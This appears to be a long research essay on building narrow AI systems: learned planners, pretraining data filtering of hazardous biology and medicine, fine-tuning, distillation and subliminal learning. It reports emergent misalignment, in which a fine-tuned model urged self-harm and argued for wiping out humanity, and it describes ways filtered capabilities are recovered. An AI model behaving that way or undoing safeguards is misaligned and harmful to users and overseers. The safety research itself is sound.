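AlphaZero's look-ahead comes largely from code that people wrote. If a network had to learn to plan on its own, the result might be the general planner that Thane Ruthenis expects in any sufficiently capable mind. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned to plan in the puzzle game Sokoban through reinforcement learning, without a hand-written search. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one careless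 push can make a level impossible.

The network stores its plan in grids of numbers, with one number for each square of the board. A high number in a "down" grid means a box on that square will later move down. The network starts paths at both the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time. If a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which leaves room for a different route.

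Of the network's 96 grids, 59 held parts of these paths. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly wiped the memory of those 59, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path grids reduced it by 41.3%.

This is real planning, since the network works towards a distant goal and abandons routes that fail. But its parts stand for things like "push the box on this square to the left", so it could not plan a delivery or a meal. That counts against the idea that anything that can plan must have a general planner, though Ruthenis could reply that Sokoban is too simple to need one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) gives related evidence that a chess network considers future moves and alternatives.

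The Sokoban planner was easy to extend within its own domain. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening its path-extending connections by 40%. A limit on the size of the problems a system can solve may therefore offer little protection.

### Joining a general search to a model of one domain

A developer could use AlphaZero's approach to build the freight planner from earlier sections without giving it a general planning skill. The developer would combine a standard search procedure with a trained network whose inputs are truck positions, loads and deadlines. Its actions would be loading, unloading or sending a truck, and its score would depend on costs and late deliveries. The system could plan far ahead, but it could not read a laboratory protocol or write an email.

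Keeping the search procedure secret would achieve nothing, because it is already in textbooks. The network provides the protection, because it has learned only about freight. Someone who wanted to use the search to plan something else would have to define new inputs and actions and train a new network.

A planner trained only on freight may still solve a problem from another domain if someone rewrites it as a freight problem. For example, if the materials in the invented glassworks became loads and the machines became depots, the planner might schedule the factory quite well, much as the Minishogi network could play shogi. Developers should therefore also test the planner on problems rewritten this way.

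This design suits jobs with a clear score, a manageable number of actions and predictable results. In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well as the real rules even when the search ran 100 times as long as in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped much less and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the learned model may have been less accurate there. Freight involves breakdowns and information that nobody has, but the 2019 version of MuZero assumes each action has one definite result and doesn't directly address games with hidden cards, such as poker.

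MuZero also needs feedback and a lot of practice. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, while human testers averaged 4,753, because a player must do many things right before earning any points. It used 1,000 of Google's specialised chips to practise each board game. A freight company can't try out millions of bad schedules on its customers, so it would need a good simulator.

Similar designs work outside games when a domain has its own kind of data. AlphaFold works from protein sequences, and genome models learn from DNA sequences. Michaud and colleagues mention self-driving cars as another case where the developer doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. A very narrow system can still be harmful, as one that could only design dangerous viruses would be.

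This design is harder to apply to software engineering and general scientific work because their inputs and actions include text. The effect of an email depends on who reads it and what they know and want, so a model that predicts this effect has to cover much more than one subject.

### The parity experiment

A developer who cares about only one difficult task may need to train a system on other tasks too. Michaud and colleagues showed this with a puzzle about parity, which is 1 if a group of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

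Each input has control bits, which say which groups to use, and task bits, which hold the data. In this small example, control bit A selects the first two task bits and control bit B selects the last two:

| Control bits A and B | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are simple tasks and the last is a composite one. A network that can do both simple tasks has an easy way to do the composite task, because the answer is the parity of the two simple answers, 1 and 0.

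The real experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each of the four simple tasks depended on its own four task bits, and the composite task depended on all 16. The networks had to learn which bits mattered. Michaud and colleagues trained 80 networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, 40 on a mixture of the simple tasks and the composite task and 40 on the composite task alone.

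When trained on a mixture of the simple tasks and the composite task, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 learned it within that limit when trained on the composite task alone. Composite examples made up only a fifth of the mixture, so the specialised networks failed despite seeing five times as many of them.

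A parity problem is hard to learn because knowing 15 of the 16 bits still gives only a 50% chance of the right answer, so a network gets little sign that it is on the right track. The simple tasks let a network find the bits in small groups and then combine the results. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer solves the simple tasks and the second combines the answers. In support of this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task from the mixture, and they took longer. But these networks still learned faster from the mixture than from composite examples alone, so combining answers in a later layer can't be the whole explanation.

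Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say they don't know whether real tasks show effects as strong. They also note that training on one domain alone works in many cases. They describe the mixture as broad, but the extra tasks were all components of the composite one. The experiment therefore gives a freight developer a good reason to include easy freight problems, such as a single truck with a single load, but doesn't support adding unrelated domains such as cookery.

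Self-play supplies easy problems automatically. A program that starts with random moves faces an opponent that is just as bad, and the two improve together. Plaat describes this as a natural curriculum, with examples that run from easy to hard. A fixed collection of expert work may have no such order. Finished software, for instance, rarely includes the small exercises its programmer learned from.

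Language and reasoning tasks may also require skills and knowledge from outside the domain. A programming assistant has to understand requests in ordinary English, do arithmetic and know something about whatever the program is for. If it needs training on all of those, the developer ends up with a fairly general system.

### Language models trained only on code

Michaud and colleagues write that the most competent AI system in any given domain is now a general one. Chess programs and AlphaFold are clear exceptions, but the claim is much more plausible for work that depends on language.

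Researchers trained language models with 4 to 32 layers from scratch on only Python files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They compared these models with specialists made by pruning a general Llama model with about a billion parameters and then training it briefly on Python. Pruning reached a given loss on Python files with a much more efficient combination of model size and new training data.

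This comparison is useful to a developer who already has a general model, but it is not a fair test of narrow against general training, because the data count for the pruned models left out Llama's enormous pretraining. Michaud and colleagues trained each Python model for only one to three days on a single graphics processor, did not adjust the training settings for each size, and call their conclusion tentative. They measured how well the models predicted code, not whether the models could complete a programming project. The experiment therefore does not show whether a Python-only model could match a general one given the same total training.

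The Python models were also tested only on Python, so it isn't clear how narrow they were. Python files contain English comments, error messages and bits of information about whatever subject the program deals with. A Python model could pick up a fair amount of English from these, much as GPT-2 picked up some French.

### Abilities that spread beyond the training data

A network trained on a narrow dataset can still learn to do more than the dataset covers. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) show this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (32 in this case) and then reconstructs the image from the list. They split handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained an autoencoder on only one group. Its compressed lists still held enough information to reconstruct digits from the other group with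 low error.

The likely reason is that digits share strokes. A network that can compress the curves of a 2 and a 3 has learned most of what it needs to compress a 5, so removing every 5 from the training data doesn't remove its ability to represent one. This network never had to name a digit, though, so its ability to copy a 5 doesn't show that it could recognise one.

Every digit comes in the same format, and the task is always to copy it, so the network can apply what it learns about one digit directly to the next. A chess network, by contrast, needs new inputs and outputs before it can attempt Go, and the two games reward different moves.

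A planner that works in text would be more like the autoencoder. If a developer trained a language model from scratch on basic English and freight problems, users could describe the glassworks to it in words, without a new format. Whether it could plan production would depend on how much of what it learned about freight applied to planning in general. The earlier planning experiments didn't test this, because they all started from general language models. Researchers could test it by training one model on basic English alone and another on basic English and freight problems, then giving both the full glassworks test, including the brief retraining.

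## Leaving a domain out of a general model's training data

A developer who trains a planner only on freight data is likely to get one that reads and writes poorly. With data filtering, the developer instead trains on everything except one unwanted domain. This produces a general model that is weak in that domain, which suits someone who doesn't want the model to be good at virology but is happy for it to be good at cookery, law and planning.

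### How a developer filters training data

The developer defines the unwanted domain and labels some example documents, often with the help of a strong language model. The developer uses these examples to train a classifier, a model that scores each document from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to belong to the domain. The classifier has to use little compute per document, because a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. The developer chooses a threshold, removes every document that scores above it, and trains the general model on the rest.

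Two numbers describe how well a filter works:

precision = unwanted documents removed / all documents removed

recall = unwanted documents removed / all unwanted documents

Suppose a filter is run on a million documents, 10,000 of which are about virology. With a threshold of 0.5, it removes 10,000 documents, 8,000 of them about virology, so its precision and recall are both 80%. With a threshold of 0.1, it removes 40,000 documents, including 9,800 about virology. Recall rises to 98%, but precision drops to 24.5%.

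At the higher threshold, the model can still learn virology from the 2,000 documents that the filter missed. At the lower threshold, the filter removes 30,200 harmless documents. Many will be about immunology or vaccines, subjects the developer may have wanted to keep, because a classifier is most likely to mistake closely related subjects for virology.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In a hard test that included many harmless biology papers, their list of 6,178 terms caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. When they used a classifier to review flagged documents, they set its threshold at 0.0105, so it restored only those that looked almost certainly harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, the list and classifier together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for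 the list alone.

Even the most thorough version of the filtering used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model, because a simple word search cleared more than 90% of the documents.

Missing labels are a bigger problem. Roland and colleagues tried filtering when only half of the training data had labels, and treated the unlabelled half as harmless. On the subjects that filtering was meant to remove, the filtered models did as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, a compute ratio of 0.85.

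### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific papers and question-and-answer pairs than the rest. Every model, filtered or not, trained on the same amount of text, so the amount of training does not explain differences between them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on published questions about subjects such as dual-use virology, as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models each scored over 50% without seeing the questions. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. In a separate version, they showed the model no list of options and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.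 Guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, plus classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. They did somewhat better when the options were shown, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible answers. Filtering did not visibly harm general ability. The apparent improvement in the third row comes almost entirely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is probably not a real benefit.

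O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models did badly just because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about science. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, after removing any with hazardous biology in them. Both models improved by about two points on the hazardous questions, so lack of practice with the format does not explain the gap. But the unfiltered model scored only 43% to begin with, so we can infer little from the experiment about how much filtering would weaken a model that was really good at biology.

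Further training also failed to fully restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. O'Brien reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that performance can improve but is still well below that of the unfiltered model. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing biology knowledge.

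The need for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning gives little protection by itself, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle would be finding good data. The project that produced the biology questions and papers, along with similar material on other subjects, cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect.

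### Filtering words instead of documents

Medical information appears in all kinds of documents. A news story about a war may contain two sentences on a disease spread by sand flies, and a document filter has to either keep those sentences or remove the whole story. Only about 23% of the web pages that Rathi and Radford used for training contained no medical tokens. In the pages that their document classifier labeled medical, only about half the tokens were medical. Rathi and Radford therefore tried filtering individual tokens.

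This requires a label for every token, which nobody had. Rathi and Radford started with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on one of Google's Gemma models. They had a language model pick out the features that seemed to be about medicine, and kept about 600 after discarding those with unreliable descriptions. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

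Running this procedure on the whole training set would have taken far too much compute, so they used the labels it produced to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier combines a network that processes text from left to right with one that processes it from right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of each token.

Rathi and Radford used the labels in two ways. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the training program ignores the model's predictions of them. In removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it. Take the sentence "His aneurysm had burst, so the family cancelled the trip." With loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict "aneurysm", but the word is still in its input when it predicts "cancelled", so it may learn that an aneurysm is something bad. Removal prevents this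 but leaves gaps in the text.

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown (calculated from loss on medical text) was more than 7,000-fold with removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

Loss on medical text is a slightly unfair measure, because loss masking stops a model from being trained to predict the words it is then tested on. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave the largest models multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored close to chance on both. The token-filtered models did slightly worse than the ordinary model in biology and about as well in subjects further from medicine.

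Their written answers were also poor. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A developer would presumably prefer a refusal to an answer like that, and a model can still be trained to refuse questions about a domain it knows little about. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with removal refused them about twice as often as the ordinary model did, and still answered other questions. The model trained on filtered documents was much worse at distinguishing medical questions from other questions.

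Token filtering also seemed more selective. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at many different thresholds. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar comparison with a model of about a billion parameters, removing 20% of the tokens by each method. Token filtering raised the loss on answers to medical questions by 3.04 and on answers to biology questions by 1.01, compared with 1.27 and 0.44 for document filtering. Token filtering did much more damage to medicine, but the ratio of medical to biological damage was about three to one for both methods. Its advantage in selectivity may therefore be smaller than Rathi and Radford's results suggest.

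The filter has to be accurate and in place early. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted a few of the classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective. A lower threshold for removing data can make up for a poor classifier, but the model then learns everything else more slowly, so this works best for large models with plenty of training. Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

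### Why filtering has become more effective with scale

The slowdown was 7,000-fold for the largest model in the experiment and smaller for smaller models, with either kind of filtering. Roland and colleagues found the same trend for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Filtering left larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size.

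Roland and colleagues suggest that this happens because small models are still learning how language works. Most of what helps a small model predict a nuclear physics paper is grammar and common vocabulary, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned these, so more of its further improvement comes from facts about nuclear physics, which a filtered model can't learn from text about other subjects.

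The arithmetic of training curves makes the effect grow quickly. Suppose an ordinary model's loss on medical text, above some minimum, falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, where C is the compute used in training. A filtered model's loss falls more slowly, in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b smaller than a. If the two curves start at the same point, an ordinary model needs only Cᵇᐟᵃ units of compute to match a filtered model that used C, so

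slowdown = C / Cᵇᐟᵃ = C¹⁻ᵇᐟᵃ

If b is half of a, the slowdown is the square root of C, so it is 100-fold after 10,000 units of compute and 1,000-fold after a million. The exponents here are invented, but Rathi and Radford found that filtered models' losses on medical text fell more slowly as compute increased.

Nobody knows how far the trend continues. Roland and colleagues have not tested it on models as large as the leading commercial ones. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review, raises the same concern, listing it as unclear whether larger models that learn from fewer examples will need more extensive filtering.

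Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the ordinary model did. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining, so filtering was relatively easier to undo. In Glarou and Jaggi's replication, the billion-parameter model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it took about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi raised the amount needed to 2.09 million tokens by interrupting pretraining every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

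The two experiments used very different tests, which may help explain why 100,000 tokens undid filtering in one when 300 million did not in the other. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered model could answer questions about hazardous biology. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well theirs predicted the text of medical papers, and compared it with an ordinary model that had trained on educational web pages and had not been fine-tuned on papers. Some of the quick recovery may therefore have come from the filtered model learning how medical papers are written. Giving the ordinary model the same fine-tuning would show how much.

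Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, argue that a model trained on filtered data falls further behind an unfiltered model as training continues, because the withheld examples would have taught it more and more that the rest of its data does not. But the same training also makes the model better at everything related to the missing ability, so it needs fewer examples to catch up once someone supplies them. On this view, filtering delays a capability without permanently preventing it.

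### Supplying the missing knowledge or working it out

The main objection to filtering is that a model that reads and reasons well can be competent in a subject without having memorised it. A user can paste a textbook into the prompt, or the model can search the web. A very capable model might work out the missing facts from what it knows about related subjects, since people once had to discover them too.

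O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a user supplies the missing knowledge. They took 1,000 abstracts of papers about hazardous biology and had a language model write a question about each that would be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models performed well when the abstract was in the prompt. Another kind of training, applied after pretraining, made it harder for the models to use the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both recovery training and a supplied abstract.

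These questions mainly test reading. Helping someone carry out a laboratory project would require combining many sources, noticing gaps and adapting when a step fails. The experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model could do that, but filtering out biology data doesn't remove those abilities. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model search results can also read them without its help. That is reassuring only if the model adds little to what the person could do alone, which becomes less likely as models get better at long tasks.

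On LessWrong, where Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues had posted a summary of their work on access control, a reader asked whether their method, which imitates data filtering, would still be useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge again. The reply was that it would. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so if someone feeds it a huge amount of virology, the developer can monitor the inputs and step in before the model produces dangerous instructions. The model also has to process perhaps millions of tokens to recover what an ordinary model already knows, so filtering at least makes misuse more expensive.

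Monitoring is a good answer for closed models. Rathi and Radford give a reason to filter the training data even when a developer has a reliable monitor that could watch an unfiltered model. A model without the knowledge has to do much more of its reasoning about the subject in writing, so the monitor has more to examine than a short question and a fluent answer. Monitoring would still be difficult if the model derived the knowledge from innocent-looking chemistry.

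The reply doesn't apply to stolen models or models whose parameters anyone can download, because no developer monitors how they are used. Filtering is especially attractive for downloadable models, since users can easily undo most other protections. But users can still supply the missing knowledge by putting a textbook in the prompt.

### Whether anyone has filtered out a skill

Most of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject. One removed hazardous biology, another removed medicine, and a third removed virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Roland and colleagues also removed the programming language Lisp. Programming in Lisp is partly a skill, but their models kept other programming languages. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for tokens related to medical knowledge, which are not necessarily the tokens that make a model more capable. A passage could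 teach a useful way of working without containing any medical terms.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in only a small share of documents. They contrast this with toxic language, which other researchers have filtered with mixed results. If they are right, planning would be a very poor candidate for filtering, since examples of it appear in many kinds of text.

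Marosi and Antal did withhold skills, though much simpler ones than planning. One was answering check in chess, where a player whose king is under attack must move it, block the attack or capture the attacking piece. They trained small transformers on chess games but excluded the replies to check from the loss, much as Rathi and Radford did with medical words. A model with 64 million parameters gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model trained normally.

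It had still learned a lot about the skill. In positions with at least two legal replies, its highest-rated legal reply matched the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% for chance. The model could evidently pick out good moves, and mainly lacked the tendency to deal with the check first.

The model might have learned this from seeing the replies, even without being trained to predict them. To test this, Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games in which no check ever occurs. They showed these models pairs of positions with the same two king moves, where the first move was legal only in one position and the second only in the other. A model that ignored the board would never get both right. The largest model, with 163 million parameters, got both right for 78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for normally trained models. It had partly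 learned a rule it had never seen applied, presumably from the many other moves that show which squares a piece attacks.

The missing skill also came back quickly. When Marosi and Antal put the replies to check back into the training data, their chess models needed less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed to reach the same level, or 3–8% counting a short warm-up without those replies. To test whether the models were just fast learners, the researchers taught them a made-up rule of equal difficulty, with the correct moves scrambled. Learning this rule took 2.4 to 16 times as much data, so the models must have had a head start on the real one. The researchers also filtered the programming language Rust out of the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model, which relearned it in a similar way.

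Retraining a small model on one kind of chess check gave a more encouraging result for building narrow skills, because the model got better at answering that kind but not another. A check from a knight can't be blocked, so the player has to move the king or capture the knight. After the model trained on about 3,000 examples of replies to knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves in new positions of that kind rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where the only legal reply was to block, that probability fell slightly, from 39% to 35%.

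None of these studies tried to filter out general planning skill or to limit it to one domain. A developer could copy the chess experiment by training a language model on freight plans while masking the plans in all other text. The chess results suggest that such a model might still learn a good deal about planning meals from the freight plans and from text about food, and that a few examples could teach it much of the rest.

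## Making a specialist from a general model by fine-tuning, distillation or pruning

Filtering only works for a developer who controls pretraining, and few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model for every specialist they want. Most start with an existing general model. They can fine-tune it on the chosen domain, train a smaller model to imitate it, or delete the parts that seem unnecessary for that domain. These methods can produce strong specialists cheaply, but it is much less clear that the specialists are narrow, because much of what the general model learned outside the domain may remain.

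### What fine-tuning leaves in place

A model fine-tuned on one domain often scores worse in others, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Despite the name, the model may still have the abilities and only have stopped using them. Training on freight problems, for example, rewards freight-style answers but doesn't reward erasing chemistry, and the easiest change is often to answer everything in that style. A model that has learned to reply with the name of a depot will fail a chemistry exam even if the parameters that encode its knowledge of chemistry have barely changed.

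A popular method of fine-tuning shows how little has to change. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes each original matrix of parameters, W₀, and trains only a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the strength of the addition, and the matrices B and A have only r columns and r rows, respectively. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together contain about 66,000. Developers often store the addition in a separate file, and anyone who has the original model can get the general model back by leaving that file out.

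In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a small added network could restore abilities that a model had lost in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to classify voice commands. Its score on competition mathematics fell from 39.3% to zero, and its score on writing short programs from 56.1% to 1.8%. They then froze the model's parameters and attached a side network with 9.6 million parameters, about 0.13% as many as the model. The side network adjusts the model's activations just before the model picks each token. With it attached, the mathematics score rose to 35.8% and the programming score to 36.0%.

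A network that small could hardly contain most of what the model knew about mathematics and programming, so much of that ability had probably been there all along. The evidence is indirect, because the repair method was trained on labelled examples of general tasks. The method also worked less well on a Llama model, whose mathematics score fell from 19.9% to zero and recovered only to 9.4%.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* gives more direct evidence from the models that seemed to lose the ability to write stories with a twist. The models relearned this ability from fewer examples than a control model needed, and ended with a lower loss. When the original fine-tuning used small steps, it removed no meaningful amount of information about the kind of story from their activations.

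A developer who fine-tunes a general model on freight should therefore expect it to keep most of its other abilities, including planning, even if the first test scores suggest otherwise.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in domains the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other groups have since produced it in many models, for example by fine-tuning on bad advice or by rewarding a model for cheating on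 harmless tasks.

Domingues and colleagues ran a large replication. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and gave them test questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions from the domain of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They measured the change in each behaviour as

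Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the share afterwards. If the share rises from 20% to 60%, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The average ranged from 0.001 for a recent Qwen model to 0.565 for a Ministral model, and was close to zero for the controls.

Emergent misalignment concerns what a model tends to do rather than how competent it is. In six of the eight models, average scores on science questions, arithmetic and following instructions changed by less than two points. These models had kept their abilities but were using them differently. The Ministral model lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

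Emergent misalignment is real but inconsistent. In the replication, the insecure-code dataset produced essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers most often use to detect it, although discrimination rose by 0.18 on the larger test. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced the effect, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training reverses the misalignment, but most of that apparent reversal disappeared when the paper controlled for answer length.

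Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly explain this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that these had shifted in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. Training on data from a single domain does not limit the changes to that domain. A company that fine-tunes a model on its freight records therefore needs to check how the model behaves on other subjects, where it is probably still competent.

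### What a student learns from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation looks more promising for narrowness, because the student can be a new network with random parameters. It never receives the teacher's parameters, only the teacher's outputs on prompts that the developer chooses. (For the same reason, researchers use distillation to make unlearning last.)

For each input, the teacher computes a raw score zᵢ for every possible output i. The developer turns these scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

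pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The student's scores give probabilities qᵢ in the same way, and training adjusts the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets:

loss = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

A higher temperature raises the probabilities of the teacher's less likely outputs. Suppose a teacher gives a handwritten 2 raw scores of 10 for "2", 5 for "3" and 4 for "7". The probabilities are 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2% at a temperature of 1, and 60%, 22% and 18% at a temperature of 5. The student can learn from the softened probabilities that this particular 2 looks rather like a 3, which it couldn't learn from an ordinary label.

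Restricting the prompts to one domain does not limit what a student can infer from the teacher's answers. A student trained only on pictures of even digits still receives information about odd ones, because the teacher assigns some probability to 3 when a 2 resembles it. Similarly, when a language model learns freight planning from a general teacher and a prompt says that a truck has broken down, the teacher's probabilities for the next few words reflect how it deals with setbacks of any kind.

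### Distilled reasoning models outside their domain

Several groups have tested how far a student model's improvement spreads to other domains when all the training prompts come from one. Most used on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher's probability for it is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower.

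Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using only mathematics prompts. When the teacher and student came from the same base model, the student also approached the teacher's level in programming, about as closely as a student trained on programming prompts did. Prompts about programming or science also brought students close to the teacher's level in mathematics.

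Student models learned as much from problems that the teacher model failed in all four attempts as from problems it always solved. Li and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on a way of reasoning more than the solutions to particular problems. That helps efficiency but makes it harder to build a narrow model, because the way of reasoning is what a developer would want to confine to one domain.

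A student can also pick up a teacher's weaknesses in subjects outside the training prompts. One teacher was strong in mathematics but worse at science than the student, and learning from it on mathematics prompts lowered the student's science score. Li and colleagues also gave a student two teachers, one for mathematics prompts and one for science and instruction-following prompts. As they increased the mathematics teacher's share of the prompts, the student's scores in science, programming and instruction-following all fell towards that teacher's lower scores. They warn that sending prompts to different teachers "should not be treated as a strict capability or safety boundary."

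In another pairing, giving the mathematics teacher more prompts made the student worse at mathematics. That teacher came from a different base model than the student and had little influence on it. The extra prompts replaced some of those given to the science teacher, which shared the student's base model and was also excellent at mathematics.

Teachers from a different base model improved students mainly on the kind of prompt used in training. A developer could therefore use such a teacher to keep a student's gains narrow, but this would not remove the general abilities these students had before distillation.

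Two other papers report similar gains outside the training domain. *SimpleOPD* (2026) describes gains in science after distillation on mathematics alone, and *SimOPD* (2026) describes gains on three tests of science and general knowledge. Huan and colleagues' Qwen model also improved at planning after it was trained to imitate a larger model's mathematics solutions.

The main counterexample is in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), where distillation on one domain caused a collapse in others. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from its own outputs on tasks that use software tools, averaged 2.88% on science and mathematics. A copy trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning averaged 43.57%. When the researchers limited distillation to the part of each answer that followed a mistake, the average was 41.31%. They attribute the collapse to overfitting to the phrasing of the tool-use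 tasks, so it seems more likely that the model's other abilities were suppressed than lost. Recovery training could test this, but the reported comparison doesn't include any.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher can even change a student through data unrelated to the change. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

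In the original experiments, this worked only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why that matters. Suppose the teacher began as a copy of the student, and fine-tuning then changed its parameters by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that shows how much each output on some input would change if each parameter changed slightly. On that input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with step size η, its parameters change by

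s = ηJᵀJd

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the dot product with d:

s·d = η‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative, so the student moves at least slightly towards the teacher on any input where fine-tuning changed the teacher's outputs, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the two models started from different parameters, J and d would describe different networks and the argument would fail.

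Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that skills can spread this way too, not only dispositions such as a preference for cats. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then had it answer ordinary requests. They removed every example whose request or answer contained words related to counting letters or spelling, which left 11,000. Fine-tuning a student on the remaining answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

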